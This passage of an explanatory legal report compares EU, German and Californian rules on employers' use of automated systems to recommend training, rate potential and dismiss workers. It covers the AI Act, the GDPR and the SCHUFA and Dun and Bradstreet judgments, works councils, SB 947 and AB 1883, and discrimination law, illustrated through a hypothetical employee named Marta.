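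The EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since 2 February 2025. Clifford Chance's *What does the EU AI Act mean for employers* (2024) describes this as a ban on AI that infers emotions at work, subject to limited exceptions. These exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* states that enforcement formally began on 2 August 2026. The insurer may not use software that infers Marta's stress from her voice. Software that looks for frustration in her written messages is probably outside the ban, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data.

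The Act does not cover software that is not AI. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output, which excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. SAP's points formula for matching employees to projects is probably excluded for this reason. If the insurer used a similar formula to rate potential, Marta could lose the same promotion without any of the Act's protections.

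The Act borrows its approach from product safety law. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who has examined the Act's employment rules, argues that this approach does not adequately address the unequal power between employers and workers.

### Access to data and solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data whether or not the software is AI. It gives Marta the right to get a copy of her data and have errors corrected. Both rights extend to the skills that software has inferred about her, so the GDPR helps in all three cases.

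Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Dismissal has a legal effect. A blocked promotion may be similarly significant, but a single course recommendation probably is not.

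In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to give employers, who can always have a manager approve the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a person whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

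By the same reasoning, a supplier's rating of an employee's potential could be an automated decision if the insurer's managers nearly always follow it. The department head who spends 72 seconds on each employee would be an example. The argument is weaker if the insurer calculates the rating itself. The court worried that the person would otherwise have nobody to ask, because the agency denied making the decision and the lender could not explain the score. If the insurer calculated the rating, Marta could ask her employer about both the rating and the decision.

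A second judgment, Dun and Bradstreet Austria, of 27 February 2025, concerns a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the explanation would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh the competing interests.

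A useful answer for Marta would be that leading a team for six months would have raised her rating from low to medium. But this right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions covered by Article 22, so she would first have to show that the rating decided the outcome.

These rights may change. *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026* describes a separate package that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to amend the GDPR. It would let employers refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Employees often request their data to prepare for a dispute, so a broad reading of "abuse" would weaken one of their main sources of evidence. The package would also make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even where a person could have made the decision. The AI Act amendments of July 2026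 did not include these changes.

### Works councils and other national rights

Some national laws give workers' representatives more power than the AI Act does. In Germany, works councils can veto monitoring technology under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers ordinary software as well as AI. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council has further rights in each of Marta's cases.

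| Case | Further rights of a German works council |
|---|---|
| Course recommendation | To share decisions on how the firm runs training and to propose participants |
| Low potential rating | To approve or reject general assessment criteria and guidelines for selecting staff |
| Dismissal | To be heard beforehand, without which the dismissal is void |

Under German law, Marta can also ask her employer to discuss her performance and career prospects. Once an employee has worked for six months in a firm with more than ten employees, the employer generally needs a reason to dismiss them, which must relate to their person, their conduct or urgent business needs. The insurer would have to prove the poor performance behind a low score, because the score is not a reason in itself. The works council's rights do not help employees in firms without one.

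Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Spanish employers must inform employees' representatives about the algorithms they use, while Portuguese employers must inform both employees' representatives and each affected employee. Neither duty depends on the AI Act's new dates.

### Rules that Europe is considering

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 shows what a law written specifically for algorithmic management might contain. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state and from predicting whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union. Only a human may decide to close a worker's account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions. These rules cover automated systems whether or not they use AI, but they protect only people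 who work through digital labour platforms, so they do not cover Marta.

In December 2025 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution asking the Commission to propose a law giving similar protection to all workers. Employers would have to tell workers how automated systems affect their working conditions, and a person would have to make any decision to dismiss a worker or change their pay.

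A European Commission consultation that closed on 28 September 2026 covered algorithmic management as part of a planned Quality Jobs Act. In *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the Commission lists more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring among the aims, and promises a proposal by the end of the year. A proposal gives employees no rights until the European Parliament and the EU's governments adopt it, and they could change it substantially first.

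### California's new laws

In the United States, states have gone further than Congress, which has not passed comprehensive AI regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, criticised the lack of comprehensive federal regulation when he signed several workplace AI laws on 30 September 2026, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

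The most relevant law is SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the data used. The law's definition of these systems includes statistical modelling and data analytics, so it covers some software that the EU's Act may not.

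These duties would apply to Marta's dismissal but not to the course recommendation or the low potential rating, because the law's wording on these duties does not mention training or promotion. Earlier versions went much further, according to two committee analyses, both titled *SB 947* (2026), from the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

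| Subject | Version of March 2026 | Version of June 2026 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned | Banned if meant for employment decisions, including promotion and access to training | No general ban |
| Using individual data to set pay | Banned, with exceptions | No specific limit | No specific limit |
| Human check before dismissal | Independent investigation | Independent investigation | Corroboration |
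| Access to data | Copy of up to 12 months' data | Copy of up to 12 months' data | Description of the data |

The March version would have made Marta's flight-risk score unlawful, and the June version would have stopped the insurer from using it to decide who gets a course. The enacted law leaves both the score and this use of it lawful, provided the insurer breaks no other rule. It keeps two narrower bans. An employer may not use such a system to infer a protected characteristic, such as a disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it.

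Requiring corroboration instead of investigation also weakens the check on dismissals, because the enacted law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the score. If Marta's score is low because the system counted too few files, a reviewer could compare it with the same incomplete count and find that they agree. A reviewer who notices the error must reject the score, but the law does not require the reviewer to look for independent evidence.

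Enforcement is limited too. The penalty is $500 per violation, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* confirms that employees cannot sue under the law. The state's labour commissioner or a public prosecutor must bring the case. Once they show that an employer used such a system, though, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

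California's companion law, AB 1883, bans AI surveillance tools that recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or that collect data from the nervous system. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) sets no start date, but the state's laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Unlike the EU ban, AB 1883 applies even to tools that don't use biometric data, so it could cover software that infers frustration from employees' messages.

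Other Californian rules partly fill the gap on promotion. From 1 January 2027, regulations from the state's privacy agency apply to employers' use of automated decision-making, and SB 947 leaves them in place. They cover promotion, pay, work assignments and dismissal at businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy law. Employees get notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. But the rules apply only if the software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. They do not cover a decision if a manager understands the rating, considers other evidence and has the power to change the result.

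Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As first enacted, it required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that was a substantial factor in employment decisions. It also entitled people who received an adverse decision to the reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 to reconsider the law's terms. The original text is therefore useful as an example of what a state could require, but it may not match employers' current duties in Colorado.

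### Discrimination law

Older laws cover all three cases, but Marta's only if she can connect her treatment to a protected characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability. EU directives from 2000 and 2006 ban discrimination in promotion, dismissal and access to training. They also cover indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without good reason. Once an employee presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. The directive that covers disability requires reasonable adjustments for training and promotion, which would help Daniel obtain written feedback.

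In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while separate federal laws cover disability and people aged 40 or over. Title VII bans both intentional discrimination and practices that disproportionately harm a group without being necessary for the job. A gap that fails the four-fifths rule can help support a claim over such harmful practices. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give these claims low priority, but employees can still bring them in court.

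A 2024 US Supreme Court judgment, *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis*, may make it easier to challenge smaller decisions. The court held that an employee who challenges a transfer as discriminatory has to show some harm, but not significant harm. If courts apply the same test to training, a woman refused the supervision course because of her sex would not need to prove that she lost a promotion as a result.

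Rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, make clear that state discrimination law applies to automated systems. They cover promotion and selection for training that leads to promotion. Employers must keep related records for four years. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) stresses that SB 947 adds to existing regulations like these.

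Employees have to suspect discrimination before they can use any of these laws, and it is harder to suspect when everyone is treated differently. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which countries had to put into national law by 7 June 2026, addresses this problem for pay. It lets workers ask for figures on average pay, by sex, for people doing the same work or work of equal value. It does not give them similar figures for training courses or ratings of employees' potential.

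### The three cases compared

| Law | Course recommendation | Low potential rating that blocks promotion | Dismissal based on a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Not if only Marta sees it | Yes, if the software is AI | Yes, if the software is AI |
| GDPR, in force | Access to data | Access, and limits on automated decisions if the rating is decisive | Access, and limits on automated decisions if the score is decisive |
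| German works council law, in force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 947, from 1 July 2027 | No | No | Yes, if the employer relies primarily on the score |
| California's privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | Probably not | Only without real human involvement | Only without real human involvement |
| Discrimination law, in force | If linked to a protected characteristic | If linked to a protected characteristic | If linked to a protected characteristic |

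Laws that mainly regulate the final decision can miss a feedback loop before it. If Marta's rating for potential is low because the software steered her away from the supervision course, the insurer could still explain the rating truthfully, have a person check it and show that every fact in her file was correct. A law that covered access to training, as the June version of SB 947 did, would let an employee challenge the software's recommendation before it affected her promotion.
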